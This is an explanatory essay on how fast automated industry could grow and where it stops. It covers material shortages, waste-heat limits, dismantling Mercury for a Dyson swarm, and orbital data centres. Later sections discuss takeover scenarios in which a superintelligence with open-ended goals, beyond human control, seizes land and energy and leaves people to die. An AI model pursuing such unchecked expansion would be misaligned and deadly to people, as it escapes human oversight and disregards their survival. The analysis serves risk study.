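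The smelters and factories that make these parts also take energy to build. Accounting for that energy and for the time materials spend in processing, Binder calculates that the energy supply could double in about 16 days. This doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month across different designs and transport times of up to 12 days per step.

But this limit applies only to energy. When Binder made energy free in his model of present-day industry, the growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then held growth back. For an economy to double in weeks, somebody would also have to redesign the production of machine tools, vehicles, robots and chips, which Binder admits are harder to analyse from first principles. Delays would also matter far more at that speed. By the formula above, an economy that could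 grow at 20 a year without delays would grow at only about 3.5 a year, doubling every ten weeks, if new factories took six months to start work.

### Which materials run short

The table shows how many million tonnes of each of six elements Binder's solar system would need at different sizes. Reserves are the known deposits that companies could profitably mine today.

| Element | 18 terawatts (about today's use) | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | 6,000 terawatts (all land covered) | Reserves |
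|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | At most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |

Caesium and iodine would run out first, at three to four times today's energy use. Neither shortage looks likely to stop growth, since seawater contains iodine and other perovskites might not need caesium. Reserves of tin and nickel would be enough for about 500 terawatts.

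Binder writes that copper would become a constraint only when panels covered most of the land, but his figures suggest it would become one sooner. Known copper deposits, including those not yet worth mining, hold about 1.5 to 2.1 billion tonnes. Solar power alone would use all of that at roughly 2,000 terawatts, with panels covering about a third of the land. The rest of industry needs copper too. An economy ten times the size of today's, built the same way, would push miners towards ores with about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the metal is mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

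Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires and motors have to be somewhat bulkier. Some specialised materials are harder to replace. For example, one type of equipment for making hydrogen requires iridium, and the world produces only seven or eight tonnes of it a year, but other types don't need it. Shortages would therefore force many design changes, but they probably wouldn't stop growth before a lack of land did.

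Going from 20 terawatts to 6,000 takes a little over eight doublings. That is about 18 years at one doubling every 26 months, or eight years at one doubling a year. Panels would then cover every field, forest and town, although heat would cause problems well before that.

### Possible speeds and likely ones

Most of these figures are upper limits on how fast certain methods of production allow industry to grow, assuming machines can do all the work. A forecast would also need the probability that such machines will exist and that whoever controls them will use them this way. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks the analysis shows very little about how likely it is. That assessment is fair, and the objections to fast growth are mostly about that likelihood.

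Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why even impressive automation might have modest effects for a long time. Production has *weak links*, steps that limit the whole process however fast the others become. If making a product takes 20 hours of work and machines do 19 of them instantly, a person still has to spend an hour on each one, so output per worker can rise at most 20-fold.

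Binder draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same arithmetic. If one task in 20 still needed people, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. The two sides therefore disagree less about economics than about how soon machines can do nearly everything. Binder concedes that the usual forecasts could be right if full automation never comes.

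Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics and the future, adds in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many technologies are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are about 90% efficient. This is a good reason to doubt that individual machines will get vastly better, but Binder's central result depends only on building many more of them.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people intend.

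### Chips and untested technology

Computer chips are probably the most worrying bottleneck. The most advanced ones come from complex factories that depend on specialised suppliers, and some readers of Binder's series doubted that this industry could double every year. Binder replied that chips would be only a small share of the equipment in a fast-growing economy, and that the industry could compensate for long lead times by expanding production. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that his model might miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

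Binder's answer also assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain, which he takes from Carlsmith's 2020 estimate. On that assumption, a $425,000 server replaces 130 workers, at about $3,300 each. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, replacing one worker would take $3.3 million of equipment, and few jobs would be worth automating. Binder expects costs to fall quickly from any such starting point. Because Carlsmith's estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 10,000, Binder's figure for chips is much less certain than his figures for steel or concrete.

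Robots that can do all physical work don't exist yet either, though today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder argues that the hardware is nearly good enough and needs only a capable mind to control it, since people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. The argument is persuasive for many factory jobs, but a surgical robot costs far more than $30,000.

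The light solar system is more speculative. Perovskite cells have worked well in laboratories, but nobody has made them on a scale close to what is needed. One catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have so far only shown it lasting hundreds of hours. Binder also relied on an AI model to design parts of the system and estimate the size of the factories. A payback time of ten days is a reasonable guide to what is physically possible, but no one has built such a system.

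### Who would buy it, and who would allow it?

One reader of the series questioned whether people would buy enough to sustain output that doubled every year. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for more than three doublings. After that, a lack of consumer demand might well slow growth, but governments could keep ordering weapons, since an arms race has no natural point at which either side has enough.

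Governments could also forbid automated factories. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed them would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbours. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much. He made the same argument about competition in a July 2026 podcast for Forethought. The argument is strongest once many countries can build the robots and chips. As long as only a few companies make the most advanced chips, an agreement among the countries where they operate could slow everyone down.

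Industry would face the same physical limits, including ore deposits, payback times and construction delays, whether people or machines were in charge. But the objections about buyers and regulation apply only while people decide what industry is for. A machine with an open-ended goal would need no customers. If it gave nothing to human consumption, Binder's figures imply that its industry could double every 14 months instead of every 26.

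## How heat limits energy use on Earth

After about eight doublings, automated industry would use 6 petawatts of power (a petawatt is 1,000 terawatts), and nearly all of it would turn into heat. A motor warms its bearings and the air around it, and a computer turns almost all its electricity into heat. Better designs get more work out of each unit of energy, but the energy still ends up as *waste heat*, which a planet can lose only by radiating it into space.

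### The planet's energy balance

Earth absorbs about 122 petawatts of sunlight and, over the long run, radiates the same amount back into space as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power *j* that an ideal surface radiates from each square metre:

*j* = σ*T*<sup>4</sup>

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius counted from absolute zero, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Because of the fourth power, a surface that warms by 1% radiates about 4% more.

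Suppose machines release an extra power *P*. Earth then warms until it radiates 122 petawatts plus *P*. If the atmosphere otherwise stays the same, the new temperature is:

*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub> × (1 + *P*/122 PW)<sup>1/4</sup>

*T*<sub>0</sub> is today's average surface temperature, about 288 kelvins or 15 °C. For 6 petawatts, the term in brackets is 1.049 and its fourth root is about 1.012, so Earth warms by 3.5 °C.

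| Power released as heat | Doublings from today | Heat per square metre of Earth | Warming by the formula | Rough warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (about today's use) | 0 | 0.04 watts | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 1 petawatt | 5.6 | 2 watts | 0.6 °C | 1.6 °C |
| 6 petawatts | 8.2 | 12 watts | 3.5 °C | 9 °C |

Waste heat hardly matters today. The warming effect of greenhouse gases, minus the smaller cooling effect of air pollution, is about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times that of waste heat. But after 5.6 doublings, waste heat would be close to that level, and after another 2.6 it would be far above it.

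### Why the real warming would be larger

The formula leaves out *feedbacks*, which are effects of warming that cause more warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about an extra 3.7 watts per square metre. The formula gives 1.1 °C of warming for that, but climate scientists' central estimate is about 3 °C. The last column of the table applies the same ratio to waste heat.

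That ratio may be too high for small amounts of heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) describes a case in which the formula gives 0.36 °C but a climate model gives 0.44–0.54 °C.

At high temperatures, the feedbacks can cause runaway warming. A very wet atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre, however hot the ground beneath it becomes, as Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse*. Earth now absorbs about 240. If it had to lose more heat than the atmosphere could radiate, the oceans would evaporate and the surface would keep warming until it reached about 1,400 kelvins. Goldblatt and Watson think carbon dioxide alone probably can't cause this, even in principle. Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to leave, whereas waste heat adds to the amount that has to leave.

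Closing a gap of 60 watts per square metre would take about 30 petawatts if nothing else changed. The real threshold is probably lower, because a planet with less ice absorbs more sunlight. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, gradually brightened the Sun in a three-dimensional climate model. The model had no stable climate once average sunlight exceeded about 375 watts per square metre, 10% more than the initial 341. Ten per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is about 12 petawatts, only one doubling beyond 6 petawatts. This is a rough guide, because the model added sunlight rather than heat from machines.

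### Fuel and sunlight

Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion all add heat that would otherwise stay stored in matter as energy. Most of the sunlight that reaches the ground would warm it even without solar panels. A panel turns part of that light into electricity, and a machine somewhere else turns the electricity into heat, so the total amount of heat stays the same. A solar farm warms the planet only if it absorbs more light than the land did before.

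Solar panels usually absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover, because they are dark. The thin solar film in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* would receive about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre at a sunny site and deliver 40 watts of electricity. If the film reflected 5% of the light, it would absorb 60 watts more than pale desert sand that reflects 35%, which is more than the electricity it supplies. It would absorb only 10 watts more than a dark forest that reflects 10%. A fusion plant that drove turbines would add more heat than the film in either place, since it would release roughly 100 watts of heat to supply the same 40 watts of electricity.

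If solar panels covered all land and reduced the share of sunlight it reflects by an average of 15 percentage points, Earth would absorb roughly 4 petawatts more. That would cause about 2.3 °C of warming by the formula and perhaps 6 °C with feedbacks. Solar power therefore allows more energy use than fuel before heat becomes a limit, but it doesn't remove the limit. Balbi and Lingam likewise find that long-run growth makes a planet uninhabitable whether the energy comes from fuel or starlight. Power that satellites collect in space and beam down lacks solar's advantage over fuel, because most of that light would otherwise have missed Earth.

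Solar power also takes up land. At 40 watts per square metre, one petawatt needs 25 million square kilometres, a sixth of all land. The Sahara covers about nine million, so the rest would have to come from other deserts, pasture, forest and farmland. Little would grow under an opaque film.

### How soon could growth reach the limit?

Balbi and Lingam apply the energy balance to an Earth-like planet whose energy use grows at a constant rate. They consider two levels of warming, 6 °C for serious harm to living things and 42 °C for the eventual loss of liquid water. At 1% growth a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable in less than about 1,000 years. By the formula above, warming of 6 °C takes about 10 petawatts and warming of 42 °C takes about 88 petawatts. Starting from today's level, energy use growing at 1% a year would reach those amounts in roughly 630 and 840 years.

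The result assumes that energy use keeps growing at the same rate for centuries and that all the energy is used on the planet. Balbi and Lingam point out that a civilisation could escape the limit by moving industry into space. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) disputes the assumption of steady growth on statistical grounds and cites ten scenarios for the next thousand years, only four of which keep growing. This is a good reason not to treat the calculation as a forecast for human society, but it matters less for automated industry, which would not need centuries to reach the limit. If energy use doubled every year, a rate that Binder thinks a fully automated economy could approach, it would pass the two levels after nine and twelve years.

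In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) give a much shorter estimate for growth driven by AI. They calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water, in 67 years. Data centres' electricity use has recently grown at that rate. They apply it to the whole world's energy use of 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts, although they report that AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

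Data centres account for about a quarter of 1% of the world's energy use. At 15% growth a year, they would reach today's world total in about 40 years, so correcting the starting point only moves the boiling point from about 67 years away to about 107.

Two other choices in the calculation make the limit look more distant than it is. Nachtrieb and Smith start from about 255 kelvins, the temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 shortens their 67 years to 62. They also set the limit at the boiling point, but *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, observes that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then. If the limit is instead the 12 petawatts at which a runaway greenhouse might begin, 15% growth in the whole world's energy use would reach it in about 43 years, and growth in data centres alone would reach it in about 83.

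In a separate simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith let AI's energy use grow at 15% a year and everything else at 2%. Solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and fusion uses up the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, by 2200. The simulation leaves out climate change, which would put people in serious trouble well before the fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith also list things that could slow AI's growth, such as higher electricity prices and more efficient computing. A growth rate from the past five years is weak evidence about the next 80, but the calculation shows that fast growth would quickly reach even a limit thousands of times above today's energy use.

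### Would machines boil the oceans?

The idea that machines could overheat the planet goes back at least to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), in which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas treated heat as one limit on how fast tiny self-copying robots could consume all living things. Eliezer Yudkowsky has applied the idea to superintelligence. He told the podcast Hard Fork that if fusion plants and computing centres multiplied without limit, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense", according to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*. People who discuss the danger sometimes go further and say that AI would boil the oceans.

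Literally boiling the oceans would take enormous power. By the simple formula, an average surface temperature of 373 kelvins, the normal boiling point of water, requires about 220 petawatts, more than all the sunlight that strikes Earth. Even that would not boil the oceans away. The extra water vapour would raise the air pressure and with it the boiling point, so Goldblatt and Watson expect some liquid water to remain up to 647 kelvins. A runaway greenhouse could start at far lower power, but emptying the oceans would take a long time. Heating and evaporating all the seawater takes about 3.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules, which a 12-petawatt source would need about 10,000 years to supply, even if no energy escaped to space.

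Few energy sources could sustain 12 petawatts of heat. All the coal, oil, gas and uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would last less than two years at that rate, although reactors that breed their own fuel would get much more from the uranium. Burning the fossil fuels would do far more damage through carbon dioxide than through direct heat. Solar panels on land would add perhaps 4 petawatts of heat, and panels at sea would add little more because dark water already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it.

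The deuterium in seawater, which could fuel fusion, is the only fuel supply clearly large enough to boil the oceans. It could release about 4,000 times the energy needed. But nobody has built a fusion power station, and Binder expects the plants to be so large and slow to build that they would suit a fast-growing economy poorly. Industry would probably depend on solar power first, and would heat the oceans to boiling only if it later built fusion plants on a vast scale.

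Warming would harm machines too, but much later than it would harm people. Solar panels lose a few tenths of a per cent of their output for each degree of warming, and computers in hotter air need larger cooling systems. Neither effect would stop a machine industry from operating on an Earth 10 °C warmer. A full runaway greenhouse would destroy that industry, because the surface would become hot enough to melt aluminium, which melts at 933 kelvins. A superintelligence that wanted to keep its factories on Earth would therefore have reason to limit its energy use enough to avoid a runaway, but that reason alone would not make it keep the Earth cool enough for people to survive.

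It could also cool the planet by blocking sunlight with mirrors, which would kill people by leaving crops without light. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas calculates that if mirrors kept sunlight off Earth, machines could release about 200 petawatts without warming it. That figure leaves out the greenhouse effect. With today's atmosphere, the limit would be about 122 petawatts, the amount of sunlight the machines' heat would replace.

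Moving into space is a simpler way around the limit. Machines there could radiate their heat away without warming a planet, and companies are already planning data centres in orbit. Nachtrieb and Smith expect the move into space to be the next step, though Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would profit from it.

In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, an interviewer asks why an AI would not leave Earth alone and go elsewhere. Yudkowsky answers that it could, but that using up the energy on Earth's surface first would let it start colonising the universe slightly earlier. The advantage does look slight. If industry doubled every year, going from 5 petawatts on Earth to 40 would take three years, so a machine that stopped at 5 and continued in space would lose at most about three years, provided its industry there could grow as fast. A machine racing a rival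 might ruin the planet to save those years. Otherwise, even a little concern for people might be enough to make it accept the delay.

### When industry becomes lethal

People would die long before the oceans boiled. The human body cannot cool itself for long in very humid air at about 35 °C. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that global warming of about 7 °C would make some regions too hot to survive in without air conditioning, and that 11–12 °C would extend those conditions to the places where most people now live. With the feedbacks assumed in the table, reaching those levels would take roughly 4 and 7 petawatts of added heat, or about eight doublings of today's energy use.

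Earth would warm more slowly than energy use grew. At 6 petawatts, warming the top 100 metres of the oceans by one degree takes at least nine months, so the full 9 °C would take many years. An industry that doubled every year could therefore pass the lethal level of power use while temperatures were still bearable. If it then stopped growing but kept running, Earth would continue to warm.

Industry that ran on solar power would probably endanger people by taking their land before it endangered them with heat. Generating one petawatt, fewer than six doublings from today's energy use, would take more land than all the world's cropland. If the machines built on deserts first, people could keep their farms for a while, but each further doubling would double the land needed. This danger could arise without any wish to harm people, if industry kept growing on Earth and nobody who controlled it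 reserved enough land and cool air for them.

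## Capturing the Sun's output

Heat limits how much energy industry can use on Earth, but there is far more energy in space. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly 20 trillion times what humanity uses, and Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of it. An agent that always needed more energy for its goals would therefore have a reason to leave the planet.

Energy use would have to double about 44 times to go from today's level to the Sun's full output. Only about eight of those doublings could happen on Earth before the heat became lethal, so about 36 would have to happen in space. At one doubling a year, the whole process would take 44 years. At one every 26 months, Binder's figure for an automated economy that also supplies human consumers, it would take about 95 years.

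### Dyson's swarm

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in the journal *Science* that astronomers look for civilisations that capture most of their star's light. He reasoned that a society growing by 1% a year would expand a trillionfold in under 3,000 years and by then need nearly all of that light. The matter in Jupiter, spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would make a layer two to three metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in about 800 years. The layer would give off its waste heat as infrared light, which telescopes could detect.

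Dyson later explained that he had meant a loose collection of objects on separate orbits, now called a *Dyson swarm*, and that the solid shell many people had pictured was mechanically impossible. Each object in a swarm orbits the Sun as a planet does, which keeps it from falling in. A rigid shell could not orbit in every direction at once, so the Sun's gravity would crush it unless it were made of something far stronger than any known material.

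### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how quickly a swarm could be built. The paper addresses the question of why nobody has seen aliens, and argues that a civilisation with a swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of its star's output.

"Eternity in Six Hours" (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes building a swarm of solar collectors out of Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. A sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

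Machines would mine the planet, fling the material into space with electromagnetic launchers and turn it into collectors. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury, which would allow faster mining and so more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches the machines as useful power.
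- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Turning a load of material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.

The first cycle shows why growth is so fast. Sunlight near Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and the first square kilometre of panels supplies 3 gigawatts, of which 300 megawatts go into lifting material off the planet. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the machines launch 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that is enough to make about 670 square kilometres of collectors.

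Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. They say the details matter little as long as the feedback works. A simplified calculation with their assumptions, in which lifting each kilogram takes 9 megajoules, supports this. It gives 36 years for their case and shows how the total depends on the processing time.

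| Time to turn material into working collectors | Doubling time of the swarm | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 10 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 years |
| 20 years | 27 months | 110 years |
| 50 years | 5 years | 240 years |

Efficiency matters less. If the machines had only a tenth as much power for lifting, the five-year case would take 59 years instead of 36. The 8.5-month doubling time is close to the 10.5 months Binder calculated for automated industry on Earth, although Binder could use records of real factories and nobody has run a factory on Mercury.

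### The heat problem

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. With the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a complete swarm could supply that energy in under two days. The obstacle is getting so much power through machinery on one small planet, not the energy supply.

Mirrors alone could not deliver that much power. Focused sunlight can never heat a target above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvins, which limits the power that mirrors could concentrate on Mercury to roughly 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> watts. Collectors can avoid that limit by converting sunlight into electricity and transmitting it as microwaves or laser beams. This is consistent with the laws of thermodynamics because the collectors shed waste heat into space.

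But the power would still heat Mercury when it arrived. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on the planet, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away. That figure is too high because the planet would be gone before the swarm was complete. But if the planet were removed over the last four years of the schedule and nine-tenths of the power turned into heat, the surface would still have to reach about 13,000 kelvins, and no known solid survives much above 4,000.

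Heat would therefore limit how fast the machines could work. The table applies the post's method to four surface temperatures. The post assumes that half of the power goes to lifting material; the last column instead uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of one tenth.

| Surface temperature | Time if half the power lifts material | Time if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kelvins (steel loses most of its strength) | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
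| 2,000 kelvins (most rock has melted) | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 kelvins (iron is close to boiling) | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 kelvins (the best heat-resistant solids melt) | 53 years | 470 years |

Storing the heat inside the planet would not help for long. At full solar power, Mercury would warm by more than a degree a second and melt completely within hours, even if the heat spread evenly. In reality, heat moves through rock extremely slowly.

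A better answer is to use much less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by stiffer struts. Film that thin, covering the whole sphere, would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Lifting that much with the surface at 1,000 kelvins would take 22 years if half the power went into lifting, or 200 years if a tenth did. Struts and power converters would add to the mass, and so to the time.

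Asteroids could also supply the material. The asteroid belt holds about seven times the mass of the film, in bodies so small that lifting material off them takes little energy. Machines spread over thousands of asteroids could also shed their heat more easily. Sunlight in the belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so growth would start more slowly. The heat objection defeats the plan to dismantle all of Mercury in 31 years, but a lighter swarm could avoid most of the heat problem.

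### Machines that copy themselves

All these schedules assume that machines in space can make more machines without people. Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial engineering, thinks enthusiasts skip the hardest part. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) discusses probes sent to other stars, but most of the problems it raises also apply to a swarm.

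Digging up rock is easy compared with concentrating the useful elements in it. Factories on Earth concentrate them using water, air and gravity, but an asteroid has no water to spare, no air and almost no gravity. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which manufacturers have to make in other furnaces. Even wire insulation is hard to replace, because nearly all of it is plastic made from oil.

Engineers use *closure* to mean the share of its own parts that a system can make. A NASA study in 1980 assumed that a self-copying factory on the Moon could reach 90–96% closure, with the rest of the parts coming from Earth. Marinko objects that the remaining parts are the hardest to make, such as computer chips, sensors and precision bearings.

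Even a small dependence on supplies from Earth would matter for a swarm. If one millionth of the thin film's mass had to come from Earth, launching those 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> kilograms would take about two billion flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, each carrying 150 tonnes. Builders could begin with chips from Earth, but they would soon need chip factories in space, and then factories to make the equipment those chip factories use.

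Several readers of Marinko's article replied that carbon-rich asteroids contain the raw materials for plastics, and that life already copies itself completely. Life is a good reason to think full closure is possible, but bacteria don't make chips or mirrors, and Marinko asks for a worked-out industrial process that turns asteroid rock into finished machine parts. A swarm's builders would have an easier task than a probe that arrives alone after thousands of years, because they could send large factories initially and ship repairs from Earth.

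Collector failures would matter less while the swarm was growing than afterwards. A swarm that doubled every 8.5 months could lose 9% of its collectors a year and hardly slow down. Once the swarm was complete, if collectors lasted 25 years, machines would have to replace 4% of them every year. In the half-millimetre version, each year's replacements would weigh seven times as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. Collisions are another danger, because collectors on crossing orbits would hit each other at tens of kilometres a second and scatter fragments among the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg expect careful coordination to prevent this.

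### What is possible and what can be built

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method *exploratory engineering*, or working out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. They assume people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can perform. They acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a machine is physically possible than to say when, how or whether anyone could build it.

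Known physics allows a swarm, since the Sun supplies enough energy and the planets and asteroids enough material. Marinko accepts that physics does not rule out self-copying machines. But nobody has designed a complete set of machines that could do the work. That is the hardest problem, and a build time of a few decades covers only the swarm's growth after it is solved. A superintelligence might solve it quickly, but that is a guess about its abilities, which the calculation about Mercury does not support.

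The argument about displacement doesn't depend on a complete swarm. Collectors that caught one part in 100,000 of the Sun's light would receive about 20,000 times as much sunlight as Earth does.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to move computing into space, mainly to get steady solar power and avoid delays and opposition on the ground. SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to approve up to a million orbiting data centres. The application called them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). On the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, a type II civilisation uses all the energy of its star.

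The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. According to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, each satellite would supply its computers with 175 kilowatts on average, so a million would supply 175 gigawatts, about three times what all data centres on Earth used in 2025. SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first satellite into service and until November 2040 to finish.

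The hardware in orbit so far is tiny. On 1 October, Google launched a refrigerator-sized prototype with four AI chips, which can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat (WXXI News, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts the output of the prototype's solar panels at about one kilowatt. Google thinks larger clusters could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 a kilogram.

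Cooling is difficult because space has no air to carry heat away, so satellites have to radiate it. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that light carbon-fibre radiators would make up only 2–5% of the total cost, but nobody has used them at the necessary scale. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each of SpaceX's satellites would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. Even if both sides radiated perfectly, the radiators would have to run at about 71 °C to shed 175 kilowatts and at 103 °C to shed the peak of 250 kilowatts. Forethought puts the practical limit for coolant temperature at 40–60 °C, because today's chips slow down at around 85 °C. SpaceX would need larger radiators or chips that tolerate more heat.

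Analysts disagree about the cost of computing in orbit. Forethought expects orbital data centres to cost the same as those on the ground once launching a kilogram costs about $100, compared with roughly $1,500 now, and thinks this could happen within three to five years if Starship's development goes well. Its estimate includes a large penalty for chips that fail in orbit, where no technician can replace them. The consultancy BCG estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground and thinks it is unlikely ever to compete on cost.

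In *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (2026), the industry analyst Glenn Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales points out that Starship has reached orbit only twice and that regulators have cleared about 145 launches a year, but SpaceX says its goal needs thousands. Canales used to work for Viasat, which petitioned against the plan, but the limit on launches is real. Forethought calculates that 145 launches could carry about half a gigawatt of computing a year, at which rate Starmind would take 350 years to complete.

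Even a finished Starmind's power would have to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 51 doublings, to match the Sun's output. Google's prototype is nearly 24 orders of magnitude short. If these projects succeed, they will show that computers can run in orbit and stay cool. But because they launch every part from Earth, they would provide little evidence about whether machines could build a swarm from rock.

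### What a swarm would do to Earth

Collectors between Earth and the Sun would block sunlight. If they were spread evenly and caught 1% of it, Earth would cool by about 0.7 °C according to the simple formula for a planet's heat balance, or perhaps 2 °C with climate feedbacks. At 10%, the formula gives 7.5 °C, more than the drop in the last ice age, and spreading ice would make the actual cooling much greater. A swarm that doubled every 8.5 months would go from blocking 1% of the light to blocking all of it in less than five years.

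Earth would still receive heat, however, because the collectors would turn the sunlight they used into heat and radiate it away as infrared. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would glow at about 630 kelvins and deliver as much power to Earth as the Sun does now. Plants can't use this infrared, so crops would fail. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but would reflect very little infrared, so it could absorb up to 40% more energy than it does now. Water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of the infrared high in the atmosphere, which makes the ground temperature hard to predict. If the machines instead pointed their radiators away from Earth, the planet would freeze.

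Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but they could still be deadly. A complete swarm at the distance Dyson considered, radiating equally from both sides, would send about 340 watts of infrared to every square metre of Earth. Earth now absorbs an average of 240 watts per square metre from the Sun, so it would have to lose more than twice as much heat as it does today.

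To protect Earth, the machines would have to deliberately leave a gap for its sunlight and keep their waste heat away from the planet. The gap would let through less than a two-billionth of the Sun's output, but Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence indifferent to people would not give up even that.

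## Whether a superintelligence would leave people alive

Some people expect that even if AI systems took over and nobody could stop them, the systems would leave Earth alone, because the rest of the solar system has far more energy and metal.

### A small cost is still a cost

Yudkowsky answered this objection in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He starts from the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>, and Earth, with radius *R*, covers a disc of area π*R*<sup>2</sup>. The share is therefore:

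(*R*/2*d*)<sup>2</sup> = (6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> / 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up this share of the sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth. The luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault had a fortune of $170 billion, and the same share of it is $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault won't send someone $77 just because he can easily afford it, since he would also have to want to. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more than 2.2 billion possible ways to spend $77.

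Whether people survive therefore depends much less on the size of the solar system than on whether the machine cares about them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 150,000 of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. A machine could keep them alive with a small fraction of Earth's energy, but if it didn't care about them, it would have no reason to, however much energy it had.

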